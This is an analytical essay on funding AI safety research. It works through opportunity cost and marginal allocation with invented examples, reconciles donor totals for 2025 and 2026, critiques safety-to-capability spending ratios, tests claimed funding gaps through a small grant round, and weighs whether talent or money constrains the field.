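# Funding trade-offs and opportunity cost in AI safety research budgets

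## What opportunity cost means for a safety research budget

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does), evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do) and oversight (keeping people able to check and correct it). Its budgets cover people, compute (the computing power needed to train, study and run models), access to models, and overheads such as offices and administration. Capability research, which is meant to make AI systems more powerful, draws on many of the same people and chips.

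Companies, donors and governments fund AI safety research. AI companies employ safety researchers and run their experiments on company hardware. Donors support nonprofit groups, academics and independent researchers. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Governments fund research through research councils and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Many donors' fortunes depend on AI, so donor funding is not fully separate from company funding. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) counts the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies among these donors, and suspects that other large funders belong with them.

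### The basic terms

The opportunity cost of a budget item is the value of the best alternative the payer gives up to fund it. Only the best alternative counts, since the payer could not have spent the same money on all of them. When a company's interpretability team uses 1,000 chips for a month, the opportunity cost is the value of using them for customers or for the next model, whichever the company values more. A donor's best alternative may lie outside research. Curi (2026) reported on one such use, election spending, in *AI safety money floods into political races*. A donor who values election spending more than funding another laboratory should judge a research grant against it.

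Marginal value is what the next dollar adds, while average value is the total result divided by the total spent. A team whose first $1 million produced a new monitoring method, and whose sixth million would pay for a third replication of it, has a high average value but a low marginal value. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips between customers, capability research and safety research. With an assumed elasticity of one half, halving the compute for capability research slows it to about 71 percent of its former pace, so the second half of the chips supplied only about 29 percent of the speed. Anyone who judged those chips by their average value would overrate the second half.

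Displacement happens when one funder's money replaces money that another funder would have given. If a foundation gives $1 million to an evaluation group that a company would otherwise have funded, the company saves the money and the group has no more than it would have had. The charity evaluator GiveWell adjusts its estimates for a malaria programme to account for displacement, and publishes a range for the adjustment because it is so unsure of the size. In a 2024 comment on GiveWell's blog, Ben Millwood asked whether such an adjustment should treat displaced money as wasted or credit it with the value of the other funder's next project. For example, suppose a project is worth 12 units, there is a 20 percent chance that someone else would have funded it, and that funder's next project is worth 5 units. The grant then adds 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6 units, or 9.6 if displaced money counts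 for nothing.

Absorptive capacity is how much more money an organisation or a field can use well within a given time. A laboratory with two senior researchers, each able to supervise four juniors, cannot make good use of a ninth junior's salary this year. The same problem occurs outside AI. GiveWell argued that Smile Train, a surgery charity, was short of skilled surgeons, not funds, for its core programme.

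A funding gap is worthwhile work that would go ahead with more money and that nobody else will fund. An evaluation project that has a lead and a plan but has been refused by several donors may qualify. *Room for more funding*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term more loosely, to mean the difference between what an organisation has and what it would need before further money brought steeply diminishing returns. The entry acknowledges that what counts as steep is a matter of definition. Under this usage, an organisation can have a gap that another donor is about to fill, and such a gap is a poor reason to fund it.

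### Splitting $10 million

Suppose a donor has $10 million, about the amount offered in Astralis Foundation's 2026 call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. The donor can fund salaries at an established laboratory, compute for academics, or fellowships for newcomers. All three have diminishing returns, and for simplicity, the value of each does not depend on the others. The numbers below are invented, and a "unit" measures whatever the donor cares about, such as expected reduction in harm.

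| Use | Value of a further $1 million once $x million is spent | Best amount | Value of the last dollar, per $1 million | Average value, per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 18 − 2x | $5 million | 8 | 13 |
| Compute | 14 − 2x | $3 million | 8 | 11 |
| Fellowships | 10 − x | $2 million | 8 | 9 |

The best split gives the last dollar the same value, v, in all three uses. Salaries then get (18 − v)/2, compute gets (14 − v)/2 and fellowships get 10 − v. These must add up to 10, so 26 − 2v = 10 and v = 8. The total value is 116 units, compared with about 112 for an even three-way split.

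If the last dollar in salaries were worth more than the last dollar in fellowships, the donor could gain by moving a dollar from fellowships to salaries, and could keep gaining until the two were worth the same. Average returns are misleading here. Moving $1 million from fellowships to salaries would gain 7 units and lose 8.5, even though salaries average 13 units per million and fellowships only 9.

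Suppose the donor then receives a fourth proposal, for a sound project worth 6 units that needs $1 million. The donor should fund it if the money had no other use, but funding it means taking $1 million from the other three uses, and even the least damaging cut would lose 8.25 units. The donor should therefore decline. With the same three uses and a budget above $14.5 million, the donor should accept the same project. Another funder, whose own next-best use of the money is worth less than 6 units, should accept it today. Coefficient Giving faces this choice on a larger scale, and expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", in favour of its most important bets.

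Real budgets differ from the example because nobody knows the curves, so a funder is comparing guesses about what the next dollar will achieve. Returns also sometimes rise before they fall. A new organisation may need a director, two engineers and a compute contract before it produces anything, so its first $500,000 buys almost nothing and its third $500,000 buys a lot. Equalising the return on the last dollar can then spread money too thinly, and the funder has to compare whole plans. Returns also depend on whether an organisation can predict its funding. *Returns functions and funding gaps*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts a large sum that an organisation can count on, which lets it take risks, with small unexpected sums, which will probably just pay for the least cost-effective activity on its list.

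### Four meanings of "underfunded"

The claim that AI safety is underfunded can mean that good projects can't proceed for lack of money, that society spends less on safety than it should, that something other than money is in short supply, or that safety gets little funding compared with capability research. People switch between these meanings, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

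To show that good projects are going unfunded, one has to name them, then show that money would start them and that no other funder will step in. A 2026 exchange under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, shows how hard the second step is. A commenter who has done temporary grantmaking for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations that he thought could each use an extra $10 million well, though he offered the list as a proof of concept and not a worked-out case. The grantmaker replied that a group can be doing well and still lack money because it wants to diversify its donors, the extra work falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, its needs have grown since the last grant, or no one has read its file yet. Work below the bar is like the fourth proposal in the example, and files go unread because there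 are too few people to read them. Only the group seeking other donors is clearly short of money, and it specifically wants money from those donors.

Judging whether society spends too little requires estimates of the harm at stake, how much research would reduce it, and what else the money could do, which a list of idle projects doesn't provide. The usual theoretical argument for underspending is that safety is a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Khomyn argues in *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks* that each company bears a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe and keeps the rewards of moving fast, so companies left alone will do less for safety than is socially optimal. That seems right, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is. Her further claim, that safety investment will lose companies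 money unless governments set standards, is too strong as a general rule, since customers will pay something for a model that behaves reliably.

When something other than money is scarce, posts go unfilled, grants go unspent and queues form. MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors, a limit that held "even when funding exists". This evidence is a summary of impressions, not a measurement, but it is consistent with how organisations hire. Those that cannot spare anyone to train a recruit hire only people who need little training.

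Comparing safety research with capability research requires accounting that uses the same definitions for both. Gan's reference case assumes that a company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. These shares are modelling assumptions, not findings. Even a well-measured ratio would not show whether safety gets too little. In the $10 million example, the correct split gives fellowships less than half of what salaries receive. A lopsided ratio between capability and safety research could also be right if capability work requires larger training runs. Equal spending could still be far too little for safety if the danger were great enough.

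So almost any combination of the four claims can be true while the others are false. If donors fund every decent proposal but few people know how to write one, no project stands idle for lack of money, yet society may still be spending a small fraction of what it should. Or total spending may be about right while the funders who hold the money overlook small applicants. Manifund, which gives individuals budgets to pass on as small grants, notes that the donor adviser Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000. A $30,000 project could then stand idle in a well-funded field. The recent growth in philanthropic money is mostly relevant to the claim that projects stand idle for lack of money. It weakens any version of that claim based on figures from 2023 or 2024, but it is much less informative about how spending compares with what the risk would justify.

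### Why the scarce resource differs between payers

Opportunity cost should be measured in whatever resource is scarce, which for an individual researcher is often cash. *Regranting in 2026*, a post in favour of small grants, describes a researcher who would have been applying for jobs if a donor had not paid him to work on AI consciousness for five weeks. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. The case shows that a few weeks' pay can be the binding constraint, but it is weak evidence about the average small grant because an advocate chose it for its good outcome.

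Coefficient Giving says limited staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more. A grantmaker recruiting for it expects a new colleague to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and writes that without the hire the money usually sits in an account for another year. Recruiters have good reason to make a job sound important, and a commenter fairly objected that the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary grantmakers who direct millions after a month or two of looking. The reply was that much of the planned work is finding founders for organisations that do not exist yet, which takes far longer than reading applications.

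If the $30 million figure is roughly right, it comes to nearly $17,000 an hour over a working year of 1,800 hours. Spending twenty hours investigating a $100,000 grant would then delay about $330,000 of other grants. It can therefore make sense for a large donor to pass over a small project it believes in, and for a funder with less money and more time to support it. But smaller funders also have limited time for evaluation. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, holds a $12 million grant to pass on to other researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, only people nominated by experts can apply because the organisation has limited capacity to evaluate applications.

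At an AI company the scarce input is more often compute. Gan found that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" serving research, model development, customers and internal use, with demand historically above capacity. An extra safety experiment therefore takes chips from another use, even when the company has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, though *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure for the commitments. Cash matters over several years because it determines how many chips the company can get later. In the short term, a safety team that gets more cash but no more chips can run few extra experiments of its own.

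Some funders provide scarce resources directly instead of money. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, and Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lets applicants ask for money, office space or compute separately. Compute credits cost the provider little beyond electricity if its chips would otherwise be idle, but if customers are waiting to use those chips, the provider loses sales.

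Money can also relieve the other shortages, but with a delay and at a rising price. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more compute and for salaries high enough to compete for top talent. A higher salary may draw an experienced researcher away from a company within months, but if that person was already doing safety research there, the field gains only the difference in value between their new work and their old work. Training a junior researcher to supervise others takes years at any salary.

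## Counting what is spent on AI safety research

Published totals for AI safety spending run from a few hundred million dollars to several billion. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what people add up. A careful count takes five steps:

1. Decide what counts as safety research, and apply the same rule to every payer.
2. Choose a year, and decide how to treat grants that run for several.
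3. Separate commitments (money promised or approved) from disbursements (money paid out).
4. Where one funder pays through another, count the money once.
5. Add company and government spending only where the payer discloses it, and write "undisclosed" elsewhere instead of zero.

### Deciding what counts

In September 2026, OpenAI promised organisations such as water utilities and community banks subsidised access to its security tools, with training and support (Reuters, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*). This may well prevent harm, but it pays for the use of tools, not research. Counting it would add about as much to the 2026 total as everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit.

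The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, awarded about $41 million in 2025, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. Almost all of it, $40.5 million, went to 208 community organisations across the United States, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The right entry for AI safety is therefore about zero, though someone who saw only the Foundation's name and the total might enter $41 million.

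Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. Coefficient's headline figures combine technical safety work with security and fieldbuilding (training people and building the institutions they work in), and its announcement doesn't give separate amounts. A strict count of research would be smaller than any total below, but donors don't publish enough detail to say how much smaller.

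### Why Coefficient Giving has two totals for 2025

Coefficient Giving says that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders last updated on 1 November, puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million. Manifund added two lists of grants on Coefficient's website, $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risk) Opportunities Fund.

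The lists total $58 million more than Coefficient's own figure, so they must include at least that much spending that the figure leaves out. The most likely reason is that the lists cover a broader range of work. Coefficient's description of the $351 million doesn't mention AI policy, and the second fund's name suggests that it isn't limited to AI.

Coefficient's $351 million is about $27 million more than the whole Navigating Transformative AI list, so at least that much is either in the other list or missing from both. Manifund found that several of Coefficient's largest 2026 grants are missing from the public database. Totals for past years can also change. In two weeks of September 2026, the GCR Opportunities total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

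Coefficient's own series is the better measure of growth, because Coefficient at least describes its scope in the same words each year. In that series, the 2026 figure is at least 2.8 times the 2025 figure. Manifund's table compares $409 million for 2025, taken from the lists, with $1 billion for 2026, taken from a separate post by Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient, which makes the increase look like 2.4 times. Using the lists for both years would be worse, because by the November bulletin they showed only $287 million for 2026. That looks like a fall, although Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. The lists are better suited to checking where particular grants went.

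### Promises and payments

All of Coefficient's figures are commitments, and many of its grants last several years. Its $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI, for example, covers three years. If Coefficient paid every grant in two equal instalments, one in the year of approval and one the year after, it would pay out about $675 million in 2026, half of the $351 million from 2025 and half of the new $1 billion. That total is closer than the $1 billion in commitments to what its grantees could spend in 2026.

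The gap is much wider at the OpenAI Foundation, which valued its holdings in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025 in its tax filing. By then it had committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for work on limiting the technology's risks, though the Associated Press (2025) noted that it had not said how quickly it would grant the money. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation expected to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the next year and was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes the $1 billion as an early tranche of the $25 billion, so adding the two would count it twice.

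According to Inside Philanthropy figures cited by Manifund, by late September the Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million, approved grant agreements worth over $750 million, and paid out nearly $200 million. In early December, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that approvals over eight months had reached $1 billion and payments had reached hundreds of millions. Depending on the measure, the Foundation's giving could therefore be accurately reported as $25 billion, $1 billion or a few hundred million dollars.

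Much of this isn't for AI safety. Sources, a technology newsletter, reported $100 million for fighting Alzheimer's with AI and $250 million for research on "economic futures", and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. If the $1 billion in approvals includes all three, at most $600 million is left for everything else. The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. As of 1 November the Foundation had published no list of its resilience grants, so Manifund's estimate that it will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 is a guess. The estimate is probably too high if AI safety means only research on models.

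### The main donors

The table uses Coefficient Giving's own commitments for its row and Manifund's figures for the rest. It mixes commitments, recommendations and payments because the donors report a mix of them.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B (forecast) | Its own count of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (estimate) | Manifund's guess; no grant list published |
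| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M (estimate) | Money it directs for other donors; it has removed the page that gave the 2026 target |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M (estimate) | Its upper limit for all causes in 2026 |
| Astralis Foundation | not published | $100M (estimate) | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Its own totals, mostly for AI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M (estimate) | Expected size of its first funding round |
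| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (estimate) | $40M (estimate) | It publishes no annual totals |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (estimate) | Awards from its 2026 calls not yet announced |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M (estimate) | BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund |
| Sum | about $510M | about $1.85B | Before removing overlaps |

About $790 million of the 2026 sum, everything except Coefficient's forecast and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total, consists of targets and guesses. Some of these figures are weak. Astralis advertised "mobilizing" $100 million, which could mean raising money rather than granting it. The bulletin lists $40 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, based on private communications, while Manifund's own grant database lists $25 million.

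The sum also counts some money twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, so part of BlueDot's $11 million in grants for 2026 may already be in Coefficient's row. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made about $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund replaced in August, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Excluding all of BlueDot's grants and the other two amounts lowers the sum by about $16 million.

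Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main funders, also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone's. If Coefficient includes those gifts in its $1 billion, another $34 million must be subtracted from the total. The full correction would then be about $50 million, less than 3 percent of the total. The overlap with Longview could be larger, since the donors it advises may also give through other funds on the list. But a bad guess about the OpenAI Foundation would distort the 2026 total more than all the double counting that Manifund documents.

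### Companies, governments and earlier years

The donor table leaves out research inside AI companies, which may be the largest part of the field. A company's spending belongs in the count only when the company states the amount and what it pays for. In October 2026, for instance, Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. A careful count would list this at $50 million a year, on a separate line because it is compute, not cash.

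Pooled funds make it hard to tell who paid. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. No one has published how much each contributed. Recording the whole amount as government spending would overstate what the government paid and count some donors' money twice, so the project should also have its own line.

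Earlier estimates are much smaller. They put total AI safety spending at about $9 million in 2017, and spending by the effective altruism movement alone (people who try to direct charity to where it does the most good) at about $40 million in 2019. In 2023 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million. A rough calculation from headcounts and salaries gave $32 million for the safety teams at four AI companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The field has clearly grown a great deal, but these figures don't all measure the same thing. The 2019 figure covers only one group of donors, and Coefficient's $168 million for 2024 may have a wider scope than its $46 million for 2023.

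### The Weiss-Blatt map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt studies technology culture and tracks the money behind groups that warn of catastrophe from AI. Her map of this funding, published in October 2026, totals $2.879 billion. Nearly a year earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported her total as more than $1 billion, from a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022.

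Bankman-Fried's presence suggests that the earlier total covered many years of giving. The new one almost certainly does too, since it is over five times what the donors in the table gave in 2025. It is also in line with the all-years count of grants in Manifund's Trace database. *Announcing Trace* gave a total of $2.8 billion going back to 2003 when the database was introduced in August 2026, and the total had reached $3.5 billion by November. Part of that increase would be old grants that Manifund had newly found. Manifund warns on its *Trace* page that AI assigns most of the cause labels and that some fund totals are the compilers' best guesses.

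A total covering many years should count a gift either when it arrives or when the recipient grants the money out, but not both. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. Its listed grants for 2025 come to about $7 million. Counting the gift on arrival adds an amount equal to 23 percent of Weiss-Blatt's total, while counting the institute's grants as it makes them adds far less.

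The total also covers advocacy, not just research. Fortune describes Weiss-Blatt's subject as hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development, and says their donors fund efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk. If the new map follows the same approach, it leaves out government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

The map can support the claim that a few donors pay for much of this work, as can the donor table, where Coefficient provides more than half of the 2026 sum. The map can't show how much society spends on safety research in a year, or whether that is too much or too little. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. The map can't support that argument, which would require evidence that the funded groups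 had changed people's minds.

Political opponents of these donors have produced larger numbers. A report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, says a network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The $5.9 billion is well above Trace's total for more than 800 funders, so it probably includes giving to other causes. Those causes could account for most of it, since only about 12 percent of the first $2.8 billion or so that Open Philanthropy gave away went to AI safety.

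### The ratio of safety to capability spending

People often express the imbalance between safety and capability work as a ratio. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, a website of charts about AI, puts capability spending in 2025 at about 700 to 1,400 times safety spending. The lower figure counts private investment in AI, and the higher one adds big technology companies' capital spending. Both rely on Globaia's own estimate of safety spending.

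Adding investment in AI companies to capital spending on data centres can count the same money twice. For example, an investor invests a dollar in an AI company, the company pays it to a cloud provider for computing power, and the provider spends it on building a data centre. The same double counting can occur when a foundation gives through another fund, but the sums here are far larger.

Other totals are very different. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected capital spending on AI in the United States to exceed $600 billion in 2026. Reuters (2026), citing a report in The Information, said OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in that year.

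| Capability side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| US capital spending on AI, 2026: $600B | All donors in the table, 2026: $1.85B | about 320 to 1 |
| US capital spending on AI, 2026: $600B | Coefficient Giving alone, 2026: $1B | 600 to 1 |
| US capital spending on AI, 2026: $600B | All donors in the table, 2025: $0.51B | about 1,200 to 1 |
| OpenAI's cash burn, 2026: $45B | All donors in the table, 2026: $1.85B | about 24 to 1 |

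The third row is wrong because it mixes two years, an easy mistake to make when donor money more than triples in a year. The other rows are arithmetically correct, but their largest ratio is still 25 times their smallest. For comparison, the compute shares that Gan assumed for a single company imply a ratio of 10 to 1.

None of the large totals measures spending on capability research. Data centres serve customers as well as researchers, and they last for years, while a grant may be spent within one. Cash burn excludes spending covered by revenue, and it includes some of the cost of serving customers and possibly some safety research.

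Company safety research causes the most trouble because it tends to be counted as capability spending. The chips that a safety team uses are part of capital spending, which all goes on the capability side of the ratio, while the safety side contains only donors' money. If 1 percent of the $600 billion supported safety research, that would be $6 billion, more than three times what all the donors in the table expect to give. Moving it to the safety side would cut the ratio from about 320 to 1 to about 76 to 1. The 1 percent is invented, but it shows how much the undisclosed share could change the ratio.

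A ratio with fixed definitions can still be useful for following one company or country over time. It can't identify a funding gap, because it doesn't measure whether safety projects have the money they need. If technology companies cancelled half of their planned data centres, the ratio would fall from about 320 to 1 to about 160 to 1, but a safety group that needed $500,000 to hire two researchers would still need it. If capital spending had grown as fast as donations between 2025 and 2026, the ratio would have stayed the same, even though safety groups could apply for more than three times as much money.

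## Testing whether a shortfall is a real funding gap

A funder can test a claimed shortfall with five questions, best asked in this order because a bad answer to an early one makes the rest unnecessary.

1. What would the next dollar buy? The applicant should be able to name the hire, the experiment or the months of someone's time.
2. Is the work good enough to fund? It has to clear the donor's grant bar, the lowest expected value per dollar that the donor will accept.
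3. Would someone else pay? If another funder is about to, the grant mostly saves that funder money.
4. Can money buy the missing input in time? The missing input may be a supervisor, computing power, or access to a company's models.
5. Do legal or institutional rules block the money? A donor may be willing to pay and have no permitted way of doing it.

A shortfall that passes all five tests is a funding gap. If it fails any of them, it may still be a serious problem, but it needs a different remedy.

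The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects, probably faced a real gap in 2023. Applications had risen from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90. Bergal (2023) reported that the fund had raised its bar at the end of 2022, shortly after the collapse of FTX, because less funding was available overall. Projects that fell between the old bar and the new one met the fund's earlier standard but missed out because money was short. Other funders might still have paid for some of them. The fund referred two grants, worth about $500,000 together, to other funders for evaluation.

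### The grantmaking.ai round

In the summer of 2026, the donor Anton Makiievskyi provided $1 million for a grant round on a new platform, grantmaking.ai. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026), the round offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for work that reduces existential risk from AI. Individuals could apply, and career changes and exploratory projects were eligible. Manifund reports that of 581 applications, the organisers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received grants averaging $30,303.

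The size of the gap depends on which rejections count. In the table, the cost of each unfunded project is set at the average grant, and all 33 funded projects are assumed to have passed the screen and won an endorsement.

| Which projects count | Unfunded projects | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 548 | $16.6 million |
| Applications that passed screening | 405 | $12.3 million |
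| Applications that reviewers endorsed | 58 | $1.8 million |

The $16.6 million figure is not a useful measure of need, because using it that way assumes every application was worth funding. Funders often reject proposals for reasons other than a lack of money. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) describes a general grants round that funded 42 of 654 applications. Some of the rejected applications had good ideas that the organisers couldn't evaluate in enough depth, some involved conflicts of interest, and some were turned down because money was short. Only the last group is evidence of a funding shortage, and a count of rejections doesn't separate it from the others.

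The $1.8 million figure is much better, but both of its assumptions are shaky. Manifund's totals don't show how many of the 33 funded projects were among the 91 endorsed. The organisers also set aside $100,000 for the writers of the best public comments to distribute, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, and those writers may have picked projects that no reviewer had endorsed. At the minimum grant of $5,000, that money could have paid for 20 such projects. That would leave 78 endorsed projects unfunded instead of 58, and the gap would be $2.4 million.

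The assumption about grant size matters more. The 58 projects would cost $290,000 if they all needed the minimum grant and $2.9 million if they all needed the maximum. Even 78 projects at the maximum would cost $3.9 million, less than a quarter of the estimate based on all rejections. The calculation leaves out any shortfall among projects that won a grant, which may have received less than they could use.

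Endorsing a project is also a weaker judgment than deciding to fund it. The three named reviewers were looking for different things, and a donor might agree with only some of their choices. A grantmaker who funds research on corrigibility (making AI systems that accept correction) argues in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that middling applications should usually get nothing, because most of the benefit comes from a few outstanding projects. On that view, a donor who funded all 58 would mostly be funding middling ones. The argument is strongest for research with a small chance of a large result, and weaker for something like a conference, whose value is easier to predict.

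Some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere. Lightcone Commons, which pools several donors' money, imports applications from grantmaking.ai and could cover the whole $1.8 million with 4 percent of its first round. BlueDot offers grants of up to $20,000 and takes five days on average to decide. Large foundations are less likely to fund these projects. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the organisers say they chose the round's grant sizes partly because large institutional funders often find grants of this size hard to evaluate cost-effectively.

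Grantees had to report any other funding they received during the round, but the published terms did not require this of rejected applicants. To get a proper estimate, someone would have to ask the endorsed but unfunded applicants six months later whether they had gone ahead, and with whose money, but this survey would cost little.

Asking whether someone else would pay can itself create a gap if each funder waits for the other. To avoid this, a commenter under *When you donate can matter more than where* suggested that a small funder give a project $50,000 at once and be repaid out of the $500,000 that Coefficient Giving later gives the project. The small funder then has a reason to back exactly the projects it expects Coefficient to like. Lightcone Commons uses a similar arrangement, in which selected people make immediate grants and the next round reimburses them.

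Most projects of this size lack a few months of the applicant's own time, which a grant can pay for straight away. So the round probably left a real gap of between a few hundred thousand dollars and $4 million, before subtracting whatever other funders have since covered. That is tiny beside the roughly $1.85 billion that donors expect to give in 2026, although the round gives no evidence about projects that need more than $50,000. The organisers had hoped to give about $1 million a month if the first round went well, which would clear a backlog of $1.8 million in under two months. By November they had not announced a second round.

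### Is money or talent the limit?

Kairos and Constellation, which run programmes for people entering AI safety, wrote in April 2026, "Our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people." Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. But it also describes grantees that can use far more money than they had. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. If talent were a fixed limit, neither could grow this much. These expansions are still plans, and it is too early to know whether new staff will be as productive as existing staff.

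Most of the evidence for a talent limit comes from interviews. For the MATS Research study of late 2025, one member of staff conducted all 23 interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and most of the interviews concerned technical work, so the findings on policy jobs rest on very few people. The study found a shortage of supervisors, but some large organisations had room for more people and couldn't hire them because of internal headcount rules, so more trained candidates would not have helped them. Supporters of the talent view tend to leave out this exception.

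MATS has an interest in the subject because it trains new researchers and depends on donations. But its finding that supervisors are in short supply is somewhat more believable because it is awkward for an organisation that produces juniors. The study's forecasts deserve less weight. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it, but MATS told a commenter that it hadn't expressly checked how well its previous report, from 2024, had held up.

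*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review written in the spring of 2026, draws on posts and documents from about three years, along with five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff and some informal conversations. Its conclusions differ by type of work:

- Research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, but senior researchers and research managers are scarce.
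- Policy organisations seem to want people who combine technical and political knowledge, though very little recent evidence is public.
- Senior operations staff are hard to find, and an unfilled post can stop an organisation from growing.
- No solid data show a shortage of founders, despite many anecdotes.

The reviewer, who had been in the field for four months, acknowledges that much of the material comes from a few prolific sources, above all MATS and its head Ryan Kidd, and grantmakers at Coefficient. Because the MATS study is one of its main sources, the review can't independently confirm that study's findings. The review also lacks data on founders, which matters for donors. Coefficient's Project Tailwind is searching for people to start new organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and the reviewer thinks there may be enough potential founders but too little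 support for them.

The most specific numbers on hiring for non-research roles come from a post by Kairos and Constellation, based on two years of running programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. In their experience, a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a programme manager or similar role often attracts hundreds of applications but only zero to five qualified applicants. They count about 20 research fellowships but only about seven for other roles, with some 300 places a year.

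The post is also an advertisement for a three-month residency to train the people it describes as scarce. The imbalance in training places is weaker evidence than it seems, because training is no more skewed towards research than jobs are. By the post's own figures, fellowships train seven or eight researchers for each person headed elsewhere, while the field employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, a ratio of very roughly ten to one. The count of qualified applicants is better evidence, but it depends on what "qualified" means. Kairos and Constellation require strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety as well as general competence, which rules out nearly everyone who has done similar work in another field. A reader of the spring review objected that environmental, labour and health movements employ tens of thousands of organisers,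 and suggested that AI safety groups were looking in the wrong places.

Whether a job has a shortage of candidates also depends on what it pays. According to the review, technical jobs typically pay better than jobs in operations and fieldbuilding, and running an organisation often brings little more reward than being a researcher in one. University organisers, who might make good programme managers, mostly aim for research. If better pay would draw them into programme management, the talent shortage there is partly a funding shortage. In the short run, though, an organisation can't get more research supervisors by raising pay, except by taking them from somewhere else.

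The evidence supports, with moderate confidence, a talent limit for senior researchers and experienced operations staff, but not the general claim that money has stopped mattering. The interviews covered laboratories, and a laboratory trying to double in size is in a different position from an independent researcher who needs $30,000 and doesn't need to find a supervisor.

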